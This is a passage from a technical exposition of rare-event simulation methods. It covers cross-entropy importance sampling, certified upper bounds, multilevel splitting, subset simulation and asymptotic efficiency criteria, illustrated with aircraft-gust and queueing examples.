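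A more flexible alternative is a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns draws $z$ from a simple distribution into draws $x = g(z)$ from a complicated one. The network is invertible, so the density of $x$ has an explicit formula, the density of $z$ divided by the factor by which $g$ stretches volume around $z$. Importance sampling needs this formula to compute the weights, which rules out many other generative models. A flow can follow curved or disconnected failure regions that a few normal distributions fit poorly. However, the analyst has to train it on failures or elite draws, and a network trained only on gusts from the right is unlikely to produce gusts from the left. Arief and colleagues count neural-network proposals among the variants of cross-entropy that improve on the basic method but still have difficulty meeting a formal efficiency guarantee.

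### Too many parameters, too few draws

Even with a single failure mode, the fit gets worse as the number of inputs grows. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) estimate the probability of getting at least 48 heads from 80 coins that each land heads with probability 0.1. The true value is about $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$. The best proposal gives every coin a probability of heads of about 0.6. The search fitted each coin's probability separately, using the best 1% of 10,000 draws per round, and the fitted values varied widely from coin to coin. A typical final estimate was $3 \times 10^{-28}$ with an estimated relative error of 30%, which is more than five estimated standard errors below the true value.

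Fitting spreads and correlations is harder still, because 80 inputs have 3,240 variances and covariances. Suppose $d$ inputs are standard normal and irrelevant to failure, and the analyst fits their covariance to $m$ equally weighted elite draws. By a standard result on random matrices, the smallest fitted variance in any direction is about $(1 - \sqrt{d/m})^2$, when it should be 1. With 80 inputs and 100 elite draws it is about 0.01, and with fewer elite draws than inputs it is exactly zero. The proposal then almost never samples values in that direction that are ordinary under the base distribution. If a fitted variance is half the true one or less, the variance of the estimate is infinite. To stay above that limit, the analyst needs about twelve elite draws per input, and more if the weights are uneven.

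Even a perfect fit can produce a poor proposal. In the one-sided gust problem, the best-fitting mean and spread give the thin-tailed proposal, whose estimate has infinite variance.

Helal and Elvira counter the collapse by blending each newly fitted covariance with the previous one and with a spherical one. They also flatten the weights whenever the effective sample size gets too low. They tested this on a problem whose failure probability is $2.33 \times 10^{-4}$ regardless of the number of inputs. With 80 inputs, the earlier cross-entropy mixture returned about twice the true value on average, with a spread of 62%. Their method came within about 9% of the true value, with a spread of 5% to 7%, in seven to nine rounds instead of a hundred or more. It used between 105,000 and 135,000 draws. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 million for a spread of 5%, so the saving in draws at this probability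 is moderate.

There are other ways to stabilise the fit:

- **Smoothing** moves the parameters only part of the way towards their newly fitted values. De Boer and colleagues recommend it mainly for the optimisation version of their method, to stop fitted probabilities from reaching 0 or 1. In the machine with 100 sensors, if sensor 7 works in every elite draw, its fitted dropout probability is zero. No later draw can then include a dropout of sensor 7, which violates the support condition.
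- **Fitting to draws from $q^*$** avoids both levels and weights. Kroese and colleagues start from a known failure and redraw one coin at a time, always subject to the condition that at least 48 coins land heads. A fit to 10,000 such draws gave $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$ with a relative error of 1%. This requires a sampler that moves freely through the failure region, and one that starts in one failure mode may never reach another.
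- **Restricting the family** to proposals that all work makes a poor fit harmless. Shi (2013), in *Rare Events in Stochastic Systems*, does this for systems in which a single extreme input causes the failure. Theory already guarantees accurate estimates for a whole family of mixtures there, so cross-entropy only has to tune the mixing probabilities.

### Why the final estimate needs new draws

Including the search draws in the final estimate saves runs but can bias the result. The proof that importance sampling is unbiased assumes that the analyst fixes the proposal and the number of draws beforehand. Suppose someone runs crude Monte Carlo until the first failure and reports one divided by the number of runs. If the true failure probability is $p = 0.001$, the average estimate is 0.0069, almost seven times too high, because a failure in the first few runs produces a very large estimate. A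 cross-entropy search also stops when its draws reach the threshold, so reusing its last round can bias the estimate too.

Combining rounds according to their observed variances biases the estimate downward, because a round that missed the heavily weighted failures has both a low estimate and a low observed variance, and so gets too much influence. Helal and Elvira reuse earlier rounds but set each round's influence by a fixed rule that favours recent ones. In the test with four failure modes, this reduced the relative error only from 4.5% to 4.4%.

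### What a guarantee costs

Fresh draws make the estimate unbiased, but its error bar is still wrong if the proposal misses a failure mode. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that remains valid in that case. They use earlier runs to learn roughly where failures occur, draw part of the final sample from that region, and draw the rest from the base distribution. This is a defensive mixture. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the base distribution, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

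$$p \;\le\; \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3\alpha(n-1)}$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the contributions $I(x_i)\,w(x_i)$. The bound holds however badly the learned region fits, although a bad fit makes it looser. In a test with a simulated quadrotor drone, whose true failure probability was about 0.0137, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138. Counting failures in a million ordinary runs gave 0.0143.

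Both of their tests have failure probabilities near 1%, and the formula does much worse for rare events. At 95% confidence the last term is about $8.6/(\alpha n)$, so even a perfect proposal can't bring the bound below that. Certifying a probability below $10^{-6}$ takes at least 8.6 million draws, and 17 million if half of them come from the base distribution. The rule of three needs only three million ordinary runs without a failure to certify the same probability.

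A sharper inequality could lower these figures, but not by much. We can divide the possible inputs into a million regions that each have probability $10^{-6}$ under the base distribution. Under any proposal, at least one region gets no more than a millionth of the draws. If all the failures are in that region, a 95% chance of seeing one requires about three million draws. So no proposal can guarantee a bound of $10^{-6}$ with far fewer runs than the rule of three requires, unless the analyst knows something about where failures can be.

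### Bounding the failure region from outside

Knowing the shape of the failure region helps in finding a good sampling distribution. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normals. Each failing input $a$ defines a half-space, the set of inputs $x$ with $a \cdot (x - a) \ge 0$. Its boundary passes through $a$, perpendicular to the line from the origin to $a$. A set of dominating points is a smallest set of failing inputs whose half-spaces together contain every failure. Each dominating point is typically the most probable failure in its part of the region. The two-sided gust problem has two, 5 and −5.

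Arief and colleagues prove that a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is efficient, meaning that the number of draws needed grows only as a power of $\ln(1/p)$. Leaving out even one point can make the method inefficient. There can be many dominating points even without separate failure modes. For example, if an aircraft fails whenever the combined strength of two perpendicular gusts exceeds 5, every point on a circle of radius 5 is a dominating point.

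An optimiser can list the dominating points one by one. It finds the most probable failing input, removes everything beyond that point's boundary, and searches again in what remains. This requires an explicit description of the failure region, which a simulator does not provide. Arief and colleagues propose Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, which learns a region certain to contain every failure and estimates the probability of that larger region instead.

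The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Under it, all failures lie in a known direction (say, where every input is positive), and if an input fails, so does any other in which every component is at least as large. So if a run is safe, every milder input is safe too. In the one-sided gust problem, a safe run at 4.8 proves that all positive gusts below 4.8 are safe, so the failure probability is at most $P(Z > 4.8)$, or 2.8 times the true value. A safe run at 4.95 reduces the factor to 1.3. Unexplored parts of the input space count as failures, so an unseen failure mode there cannot make the bound too low.

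With several inputs, each safe run shows that every point in a box with one corner at the origin is safe. The combined boxes have a jagged edge with far too many dominating points, so the method trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures. It then adjusts the network's threshold until the region that the network classifies as safe lies within the boxes. The network's boundary is made of flat pieces, which makes the search for dominating points feasible. The final importance sampling run checks only how the network classifies each draw, so it doesn't need the simulator.

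In the two-input problem, the first stage used draws from the single normal distribution that had missed one of the two places where failure is most likely. The upper and lower bounds still contained the true probability in every case. The network's region had two dominating points, while the boxes alone had 64 and gave an upper bound up to a hundred times looser. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low on the same problem.

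A second experiment simulated a car following another, with 15 random accelerations of the car in front. The network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Arief and colleagues report that, for a crash probability of around $10^{-8}$, 1,000 runs are enough for a relative error of about 1%, and that this takes 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. The 1% is the sampling error of the bound and does not include the gap between the bound and the crash probability. Arief and colleagues also describe this problem as only close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

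The other assumptions are milder. The theory requires inputs that are normal or have another distribution without heavy tails, and the bound is tight only if some first-stage runs land close to the edge of the failure region. The longer version, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, allows the system's inner workings to be unknown but requires a known input distribution. Monotonicity is the hardest assumption to justify. If an analyst assumes that only gusts from the right are dangerous, the proof is valid for those gusts but does not cover gusts from the left. Treating every combination of directions separately would cover both directions for every input, but 15 inputs have 32,768 combinations.

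## How do splitting and subset simulation reach a rare event in stages?

The cross-entropy method uses a series of levels to find a proposal distribution and has no further use for them after that. Splitting keeps the base distribution and builds the estimate from the levels themselves. Let $\ell_1 < \ell_2 < \dots < \ell_K$ be values of the score function, with the last one at the failure threshold, and let $A_k$ be the event that a run's score reaches $\ell_k$ at some point. A run that reaches one level has also reached every lower one, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

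$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1})$$

A probability of $10^{-6}$ is the product of six factors of 0.1. Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 10% takes only 900 runs. But the sixth factor applies only to runs that have already reached the fifth level, and ordinary simulation produces one such run in 100,000. Splitting and subset simulation generate these runs from runs that have already reached earlier levels.

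### Copying the runs that come closer

In the simplest version, every run that reaches a new level splits into $R$ copies, which continue from the same state with fresh random inputs. Each copy carries $1/R$ of the original's weight, so the estimate is unbiased for any $R$.

The choice of $R$ affects the method's efficiency. If a run has a 10% chance of reaching the next level, ten copies keep the number of surviving runs roughly constant. Twenty copies double it at every level, giving about a million runs for each initial one after twenty levels, while five copies halve it at every level, so failures become rare again. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999), in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, prove that the right number of copies is one divided by the chance of reaching the next level. If that is not a whole number, the analyst can vary $R$ at random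 around it without introducing bias.

Their proof treats the copies as a family tree in which each generation is the set of runs that reached one more level. If the chance of reaching the next level is always $q$ and $R = 1/q$, one tree with $K$ levels gives an estimate with relative variance $K(1-q)$. For six levels and $q = 0.1$ this is 5.4, so 540 trees give a relative error of 10%. Each tree takes 60 partial runs on average, so the total is 32,400 partial runs, compared with $10^8$ complete runs for crude Monte Carlo.

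The size of a single tree is unpredictable, however. Fixed-effort splitting avoids this by setting the number of runs at each level in advance, say $N = 1{,}000$:

1. Start 1,000 runs from the beginning and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends without reaching it. Save the complete state of the simulator for every run that reached the level.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from states picked at random from the saved ones, with fresh random inputs, and stop each when it reaches the second level or ends.
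3. Continue in this way up to the last level, and multiply the fractions of runs that succeeded at each stage.

This estimate is also unbiased. If every saved state offers the same chance $p_k$ of reaching the next level, the fractions are independent and the relative variance of their product is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1+\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}\right)-1 \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}$$

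With six factors of 0.1, the sum is $6 \times 0.009 = 0.054$, which gives a relative error of 23%. For a given number of levels, the sum is smallest when all the factors are equal. The exact size of the factors matters little. If every partial run takes the same computing time, factors of about 0.2 give the lowest variance for a given total computing time, but factors of 0.1 raise the variance by only 10%.

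RESTART, which Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano introduced in 1991 for telecommunications, saves work on runs that fall back. When a run crosses a level from below, the simulator saves the state and starts $R-1$ additional copies. Each additional copy stops when it drops below the level at which it started. The original run continues below the level and splits again if it crosses back up. Each of the $R$ runs carries $1/R$ of the weight above the level, and the original carries the full weight below it. This leaves the expected value unchanged because all $R$ runs were statistically identical when they split. RESTART suits systems such as a telephone exchange, where a queue may cross the same length thousands of times and spends most of its time far below the critical length. The Villén-Altamiranos recommended levels that a run reaches with probability of about $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, and about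 seven copies at each.

### Setting the levels during the run

All these versions require the analyst to choose the levels beforehand, without knowing how hard each one is to reach. In 2007 Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader introduced adaptive multilevel splitting, which takes the levels from the runs:

1. Simulate $N$ complete runs from the base distribution and record the highest score that each one reaches.
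2. Make the lowest of these $N$ scores the current level, and discard the run that produced it.
3. Pick one of the remaining runs at random and copy it up to the moment when it first exceeds the current level. Simulate the rest with fresh random inputs, so that there are $N$ runs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all $N$ runs have reached the failure threshold.

At each replacement, a fraction $1 - 1/N$ of the runs lies above the new level, so the estimate after $J$ replacements is $\hat p = (1-1/N)^J$. The analyst can instead replace the $k$ lowest runs at once, which changes the factor to $1-k/N$ and requires a final correction for the fraction of runs that have failed.

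Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities*, found the exact distribution of this estimate for an idealised case, in which each replacement is an independent draw from the base distribution restricted to scores above the current level. The result follows from rescaling the score $s$ to $t = -\ln P(\text{score} > s)$. On this scale failure lies at $\ln(1/p)$, which is 13.8 for $p = 10^{-6}$, and the initial runs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the distance by which a run exceeds the current level is also exponential with mean 1, whatever the level. The smallest of $N$ such distances averages $1/N$, so the level rises in random steps of that average size, and the number of replacements $J$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = N\ln(1/p)$.

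For a Poisson variable, $\mathbb{E}[a^J] = e^{\lambda(a-1)}$. Setting $a = 1-1/N$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = e^{-\lambda/N} = p$, so the estimate has no bias. Setting $a = (1-1/N)^2$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat p^2] = p^2\,p^{-1/N}$, and hence

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = p^{-1/N} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}$$

With $p = 10^{-6}$ and $N = 1{,}000$ this is 0.0139, so the relative error is about 12%. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% below the estimate to 26% above it. The method takes about 14,800 draws, including the first thousand, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need 72 million for the same error.

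Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for every $k$ and that replacing one run at a time gives the lowest variance and requires the least computation when $N$ is large. However, thousands of replacements must then happen in sequence, which makes poor use of a computer with many processors. Walter (2014), in *Moving Particles*, shows that in the idealised case the runs climb independently of each other, and a single run needs on average only $\ln(1/p)$ replacements to reach failure, or about 14 for a one-in-a-million event. Many small groups can therefore climb in parallel, and the analyst adds up their replacement counts. Walter recommends at least ten runs per group because, in practice, replacements start from copies of other runs in the group.

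### Subset simulation

Restarting a copy halfway works only for simulations that unfold in time. A beam under a random load has no halfway point, only a set of inputs and a resulting stress. Subset simulation, which the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, instead looks for new inputs close to those that have already produced high scores. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, describe the procedure, which looks like this with 1,000 samples per level:

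1. Draw 1,000 sets of inputs from the base distribution, run the simulator on each, and rank them by score.
2. Place the first level halfway between the 100th and the 101st highest score, so that a tenth of the samples exceed it.
3. Use each of those 100 samples as the starting point of a Markov chain, a sequence in which each new sample is a random modification of the last. Nine steps per chain bring the number of samples above the level back to 1,000.
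4. Rank the new samples, set the next level in the same way, and repeat until at least 100 of the 1,000 samples fail.

The estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed levels, times the fraction of failures in the last set. Each completed level contributes exactly 0.1 by construction, so its sampling error comes from where the level ends up. A level that is slightly too low or too high has a true probability a little above or below 0.1.

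The Markov chain must produce samples that follow the base distribution restricted to scores above the level. Au and Beck adapted the Metropolis algorithm, a standard method for this. Suppose an aircraft fails when a sideways gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-6}$. The third level then lies near 3.09. If a chain is at 3.3 and the proposed step leads to 3.5, the base density at 3.5 is 0.51 times the density at 3.3, so the chain accepts the step with probability 0.51. A step to 2.9 always passes this test because weaker gusts are more probable, but the simulator then returns a score below 3.09, so the chain stays at 3.3 and counts that sample again. The starting points already follow the right distribution, so the chains need no warm-up period.

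The original Metropolis algorithm fails when there are many inputs. If it changes 1,000 standard normal inputs at once, each by a random step with a standard deviation of 1, the proposed point is almost always less probable than the current one by a factor of around $e^{500}$, so the chain practically never moves. Au and Beck's version accepts or rejects the change to each input separately before running the simulator. About 70% of the changes are accepted, so the candidate has about 700 new inputs. The simulator then runs once per candidate to check whether the score is still above the level.

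For $p = 10^{-6}$, subset simulation needs six factors of 0.1. The first set takes 1,000 runs, and each of the other five takes 900 because 100 samples carry over, for a total of 5,500 runs. If all samples were independent, the relative variance would be $6 \times 0.009 = 0.054$, as in fixed-effort splitting, and the relative error would be 23%. But successive samples in a chain resemble each other, which raises the variance of the last five factors. If their variance triples, the total becomes $0.009 + 5 \times 0.027 = 0.144$ and the relative error is 38%. Beck and Zuev report that with well-chosen steps the variance roughly quadruples, which gives a relative error of 43%.

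| Method, for $p = 10^{-6}$ | Simulator runs | Relative error | Crude Monte Carlo runs for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation, independent samples | 5,500 | 23% | 19 million |
| Subset simulation, variance of last five factors tripled | 5,500 | 38% | 6.9 million |
| Subset simulation, variance of last five factors quadrupled | 5,500 | 43% | 5.3 million |
| One replacement at a time, $N = 1{,}000$, exact draws | 14,800 | 12% | 72 million |
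| One replacement at a time, $N = 1{,}000$, 20 chain steps each | 277,000 | 12% | 72 million |

An error of 43% may be good enough to tell $10^{-6}$ from $10^{-5}$, but reducing it to 10% requires more samples per level. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) gives the required number as 5,400 if the samples are independent.

The last row of the table applies when the simulation cannot restart halfway and replacements have to come from a Markov chain. Walter uses the customary 20 steps per replacement to make each new sample nearly independent of the one it came from. With these steps, the method with the lowest theoretical variance needs more runs than subset simulation, which would reach 12% with roughly 57,000 to 75,000 runs under the correlations in the table.

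The step size needs tuning. Small steps produce near-copies, while large ones mostly land below the level, so the chain stays where it is. Beck and Zuev suggest adjusting the step size until the chain accepts 30% to 50% of its candidates. The algorithm in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) targets an acceptance rate of 44%.

### Which versions are unbiased

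Simple splitting, fixed-effort splitting and RESTART are unbiased when the levels are fixed in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting is also unbiased in the idealised case, and *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends this result to realistic simulations, where the runs advance in discrete time steps and replacements start from copied states. The algorithm must discard all runs that tie for the lowest score, because otherwise the factor $1-k/N$ is wrong.

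Bréhier and colleagues note that drawing replacements from a Metropolis chain introduces a bias, which vanishes as the chains get longer. According to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017), subset simulation is biased because the samples are correlated and because the same samples both set the levels and enter the estimate. This bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the relative error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with 1,000 samples per level the bias is negligible by comparison. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) prove that, in large samples, adaptive levels are as precise as fixed levels in the best possible positions.

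### What the simulator has to allow

Splitting a run requires a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it. For two aircraft, that state includes their positions and speeds and anything the avoidance software stores, which may include a record of earlier sensor readings. A copy that starts without that record behaves differently from the original.

The copies must also receive new random inputs after the split. If a simulator draws all its randomness at the start (the geometry of the encounter, the reaction time of each pilot), ten copies follow the same path and provide no more information than one. The problem is milder when only some of the randomness is drawn at the start. Beck and Zuev point out that copied trajectories inherit their parent's uncertain parameters, so splitting cannot explore other values.

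Subset simulation avoids both requirements because it changes the inputs and reruns the simulator from the beginning. However, it needs control over every random input. It also works for static problems, such as a neural network that turns an input into an output in a single pass. It works less well for chaotic systems, where a small change to an early input alters everything afterwards, so most candidates lose the high score of the sample they came from. For simulations in time, splitting takes slightly less computation because the first part of each copied run already exists. Beck and Zuev also describe a hybrid that splits trajectories and uses Markov chains to vary the parameters.

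Finally, splitting works only if the rare event develops in stages. If a single sudden fault with probability $10^{-6}$ causes the failure, no run is partway to failure, so splitting has no promising runs to copy. Importance sampling handles this case easily by making the fault more common in the simulation.

### When the usual route leads elsewhere

The score function has to rank runs roughly by their chance of failing. Suppose the score in an aircraft encounter is how close the two aircraft have come, with one level at 1,000 feet. Turbulence brings them that close in 10% of encounters, but the avoidance system works so well in these cases that only one in a million ends in failure. In one encounter in 10,000, an altimeter that has slowly drifted from the true height brings them that close. The avoidance system relies on the altimeter, so one in ten of these cases ends in failure.

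Turbulence contributes $0.1 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-7}$ to the failure probability and altimeter drift contributes $10^{-4} \times 0.1 = 10^{-5}$. So 99% of failures come from drift, although 99.9% of the runs that reach 1,000 feet get there through turbulence. If the analyst starts 1,000 runs, about 100 reach the level, and there is a 90% chance that none of them involves drift. The later levels then give an accurate estimate of the turbulence contribution, about $10^{-7}$, but this is a hundred times lower than the total failure probability. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one run involves drift. It makes up a hundredth of the runs at the level, so the estimate is about $10^{-4}$, ten times too high.

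The average of all these estimates is correct, but repeating the calculation ten times is a poor check, because in 37% of cases all ten repetitions miss the drift and give about the same wrong answer. Adding levels beyond 1,000 feet doesn't help either, because it only produces more copies of runs with a working altimeter.

This is the "apparent bias" that overly strong importance sampling can also produce. Glasserman and colleagues proved in their 1998 paper that it affects splitting whenever failing runs usually pass through states that are rare among all the runs that reach a middle level. They also measured it in a small network where customers wait at one counter and then at another. The rare event was that both queues reached a great length before the network next emptied, and each successive level required both queues to be longer.

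In one configuration, the rare event usually happened when the first queue grew beyond its target length and the second then filled up while the first drained. A typical run that reached a middle level had two queues of moderate length, so it was not on the usual path to the rare event. After 16 hours of computing and about 12 billion simulated steps, the estimate for the longest queues was five orders of magnitude below the exact value. The estimates were much better in a second configuration, where both queues usually grew together, but the relative error still grew with queue length, and the 99% confidence interval for the rarest event missed the true value by a wide margin. By contrast, when runs could enter each level through only a limited number of states, simulations on the same computer had reached relative errors below 20% in less than ten minutes.

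Subset simulation has the same weakness. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* notes that the standard algorithm assumes the region above each level gradually takes on the shape of the failure region, and may sample in the wrong direction if it doesn't. The gusts from the left in the earlier example violate this assumption. After a few levels all the chains are on the right-hand side, no reasonable step takes them to the other side, and the estimate is again half the true probability.

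### The ideal score and ways to approximate it

The ideal score of a state is the probability that a run in that state will go on to fail. Researchers in molecular dynamics, who use splitting to study how molecules change shape, call this function the committor. An encounter with a drifting altimeter would score much higher than one at the same distance with only turbulence. The score would also depend on the time left, because two aircraft on converging paths are in less danger if the encounter is about to end.

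If the runs rise through the levels without jumps, all runs that reach a given level of the committor have the same chance of failing, and the relative variance falls to the idealised value of about $\ln(1/p)/N$. *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) cites this as the best that splitting can achieve for large $N$. Like the perfect proposal in importance sampling, the committor is unavailable, because its value at the starting state is $p$, the probability being estimated.

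The committor is easier to approximate than the perfect proposal in one respect, because adaptive multilevel splitting uses only the ranking of the runs. Any function that ranks states in the same order as the committor therefore gives the same result. For a model with a finite list of states, such as a machine whose components fail and get repaired, a program can derive a score by searching backwards from the failed states and counting how many more faults each state needs to reach failure. If the components differ greatly in reliability, the program should give each fault a weight that reflects its probability.

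For larger simulators, a program can learn the score from data. The committor $h$ equals 1 in failed states and 0 where a run has ended safely, and everywhere else its value is the average value one time step later:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x\right]$$

A neural network can learn to satisfy this equation on states from simulated runs. Ordinary runs contain no failures, so the analyst starts with a crude score such as distance, runs splitting with it, trains the network on the results, and repeats with the improved score. But if none of the runs contain a drifting altimeter, the network can't learn that one is dangerous, so a score that starts as distance alone may never account for it. As with cross-entropy, the final estimate should come from new runs, with the trained network held fixed.

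Adaptive multilevel splitting is unbiased for any score function, so an analyst can test its estimates by running it with two quite different scores, such as distance and the combined size of the sensor errors, and comparing the averages. If the averages differ by more than their error bars allow, at least one of the scores is missing a route to failure. Both scores may still be missing the same route even if the averages agree.

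Bernard and colleagues avoid missing failure regions by assuming a known limit on how fast the score can change as the inputs change. They divide the input space into cubes and run the simulator at the centre of each. If the score there is far enough below the failure threshold, the limit guarantees that the whole cube is safe, and if it is far enough above, the whole cube fails. The method divides the undecided cubes further and counts any that remain undecided as failures in the upper bound on $p$, so a failure region hidden behind safe inputs cannot make that bound too low. With $d$ inputs and $n$ simulator runs, the guaranteed gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$, so with ten inputs, halving it takes 512 times as many runs. Bernard and colleagues call this guarantee very pessimistic in most situations, but they prove that no deterministic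 method can improve on the rate under the same assumptions.

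## When does an estimate stay accurate as the event becomes rarer?

Importance sampling with a tilted proposal estimates the chance of a gust above 5 to within 10% in about 570 draws. Suppose the manufacturer strengthens the aircraft so that only gusts above 10 bring it down. Crude Monte Carlo would then need more than $10^{25}$ draws, and importance sampling might become impractical too. Theorists address such questions by studying a family of events whose probability $p$ goes to zero and working out how fast the required number of runs grows.

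Let $Y$ be the result of one run, which for importance sampling is the weight of the draw, or zero if it does not fail. $Y$ is never negative and its expected value is $p$. The criteria all concern the ratio

$$m = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{p^2} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{p^2}$$

Reaching a relative error of $r$ takes $n = (m-1)/r^2$ runs. The table lists the standard criteria from strongest to weakest, and each implies those below it.

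| Criterion | Condition as $p \to 0$ | Runs for a fixed relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing relative error | $m \to 1$ | Eventually a single run is enough |
| Bounded relative error | $m$ stays below a fixed number | Stay below a fixed number |
| Logarithmic efficiency | $\ln \mathbb{E}[Y^2] / \ln p \to 2$ | Grow more slowly than any power of $1/p$ |

The condition for logarithmic efficiency is easier to read after substituting $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = m p^2$:

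$$\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{\ln p} = 2 - \frac{\ln m}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If $m$ grows like $p^{-a}$, the quotient tends to $2-a$. It cannot exceed 2, because the mean square of any variable is at least the square of its mean. In queueing and finance, the best available estimators often reach only this weaker standard, as L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues note in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*.

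All three conditions describe the limit as $p \to 0$, so an estimator can satisfy them and still be useless at the probability the analyst cares about. If $m$ is $(\ln(1/p))^6$, the estimator is logarithmically efficient, but at $p = 10^{-6}$ it needs seven times as many runs as crude Monte Carlo. An estimator with bounded relative error can also be useless, because the bound may be enormous. Tuffin gives results for a machine with three kinds of parts, twelve of each, that fails when fewer than two parts of any kind still work. A standard proposal for such machines makes breakdowns about as common as repairs. The resulting estimator provably has bounded relative error, but in the hardest case it returned $1.8 \times 10^{-40}$ for a probability of $3.9 \times 10^{-28}$.

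Vanishing relative error can occur in practice. Tuffin also estimates the probability that two points in a network of 30 links lose contact. His proposal draws the links one at a time and bases each link's failure probability on the most probable set of link failures that would still disconnect the points. The relative error per run falls from 1.2 when each link fails with probability 0.1 to 0.017 when each fails with probability 0.0001, where the probability of losing contact is $2 \times 10^{-12}$. One run takes 16 times as long as a crude Monte Carlo run, but crude Monte Carlo would need $5 \times 10^{13}$ runs for a relative error of 10%.

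The criteria need a correction for such differences in computing time. Without one, anybody could give crude Monte Carlo bounded relative error by calling the average of $1/p$ runs a single run. Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues therefore multiply $m$ by the expected time per run and require the product to stay bounded (*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, 2007, the short version of the same work). This correction can also help an estimator whose relative error is unbounded. If $m$ doubles whenever the time per run halves, the total computing time stays bounded. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that the expected time can still mislead when running times vary widely, because a fixed time limit may then be too short to finish even one run.

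### The normal tail

For $P(Z > c)$ and a normal proposal with mean $c$, the same steps as for the gust above 5 give the second moment

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = e^{c^2}\,P(Z > 2c)$$

For large $x$, $P(Z > x)$ is close to $\varphi(x)/x$. Using this for both probabilities gives

$$m \approx \frac{e^{c^2}\, e^{-2c^2}/(2c\sqrt{2\pi})}{e^{-c^2}/(2\pi c^2)} = c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \approx 1.25\,c$$

The exponentials cancel and leave a factor that grows in proportion to $c$, so the relative error grows without bound. But $\ln(1/p)$ grows like $c^2/2$, much faster than $\ln m$, so the estimator is still logarithmically efficient.

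| $c$ | $p$ | $m$ | Draws for 10% relative error | $\ln \mathbb{E}[Y^2]/\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 4.4 | 340 | 1.78 |
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6.7 | 570 | 1.87 |
| 10 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | 12.7 | 1,200 | 1.95 |
| 20 | $2.8 \times 10^{-89}$ | 25.2 | 2,400 | 1.98 |

The strengthened aircraft costs about twice as many draws as the original, so the missing bound hardly matters here.

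With rate $c$, the exponential proposal that starts at the threshold has vanishing relative error, because its relative variance shrinks like $5/c^4$. If the analyst mistakenly sets the rate to $c/2$, the relative variance approaches 1/3. The relative error is then bounded, and about 33 draws bring it to 10% however rare the gust is.

Crude Monte Carlo has $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = p$, so its quotient is 1. Idealised adaptive splitting with $N$ runs has $m = p^{-1/N}$, so its quotient is $2 - 1/N$, which falls short of logarithmic efficiency for any fixed $N$. When $N = 1$, the method is crude Monte Carlo and the two formulas agree. When $N = 1{,}000$, the shortfall doesn't matter in practice, because the relative error reaches 100% only at $p \approx 10^{-301}$.

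To hold the relative error at $r$, the analyst has to raise $N$ to about $\ln(1/p)/r^2$. The total number of draws is then about $(\ln(1/p))^2/r^2$, which grows more slowly than any power of $1/p$. A 10% error requires about 20,000 draws at $p = 10^{-6}$ and 79,000 at $p = 10^{-12}$. At $p = 7.6 \times 10^{-24}$, it requires about 290,000 draws, compared with 1,200 for the tilt, but the tilt requires the analyst to know where the failures are.

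### When the error bar itself is unreliable

An analyst has to estimate the variance from the same draws as $p$, and bounded relative error does not make that variance estimate reliable. Suppose each draw returns $\sqrt p$ with probability $p$ and otherwise returns a value just below $p$. For $p = 10^{-6}$, about one draw in a million returns a thousand times the true answer. These rare draws add $p \times (\sqrt p)^2 = p^2$ to the second moment, so $m$ is about 2 at every $p$ and the relative error is bounded.

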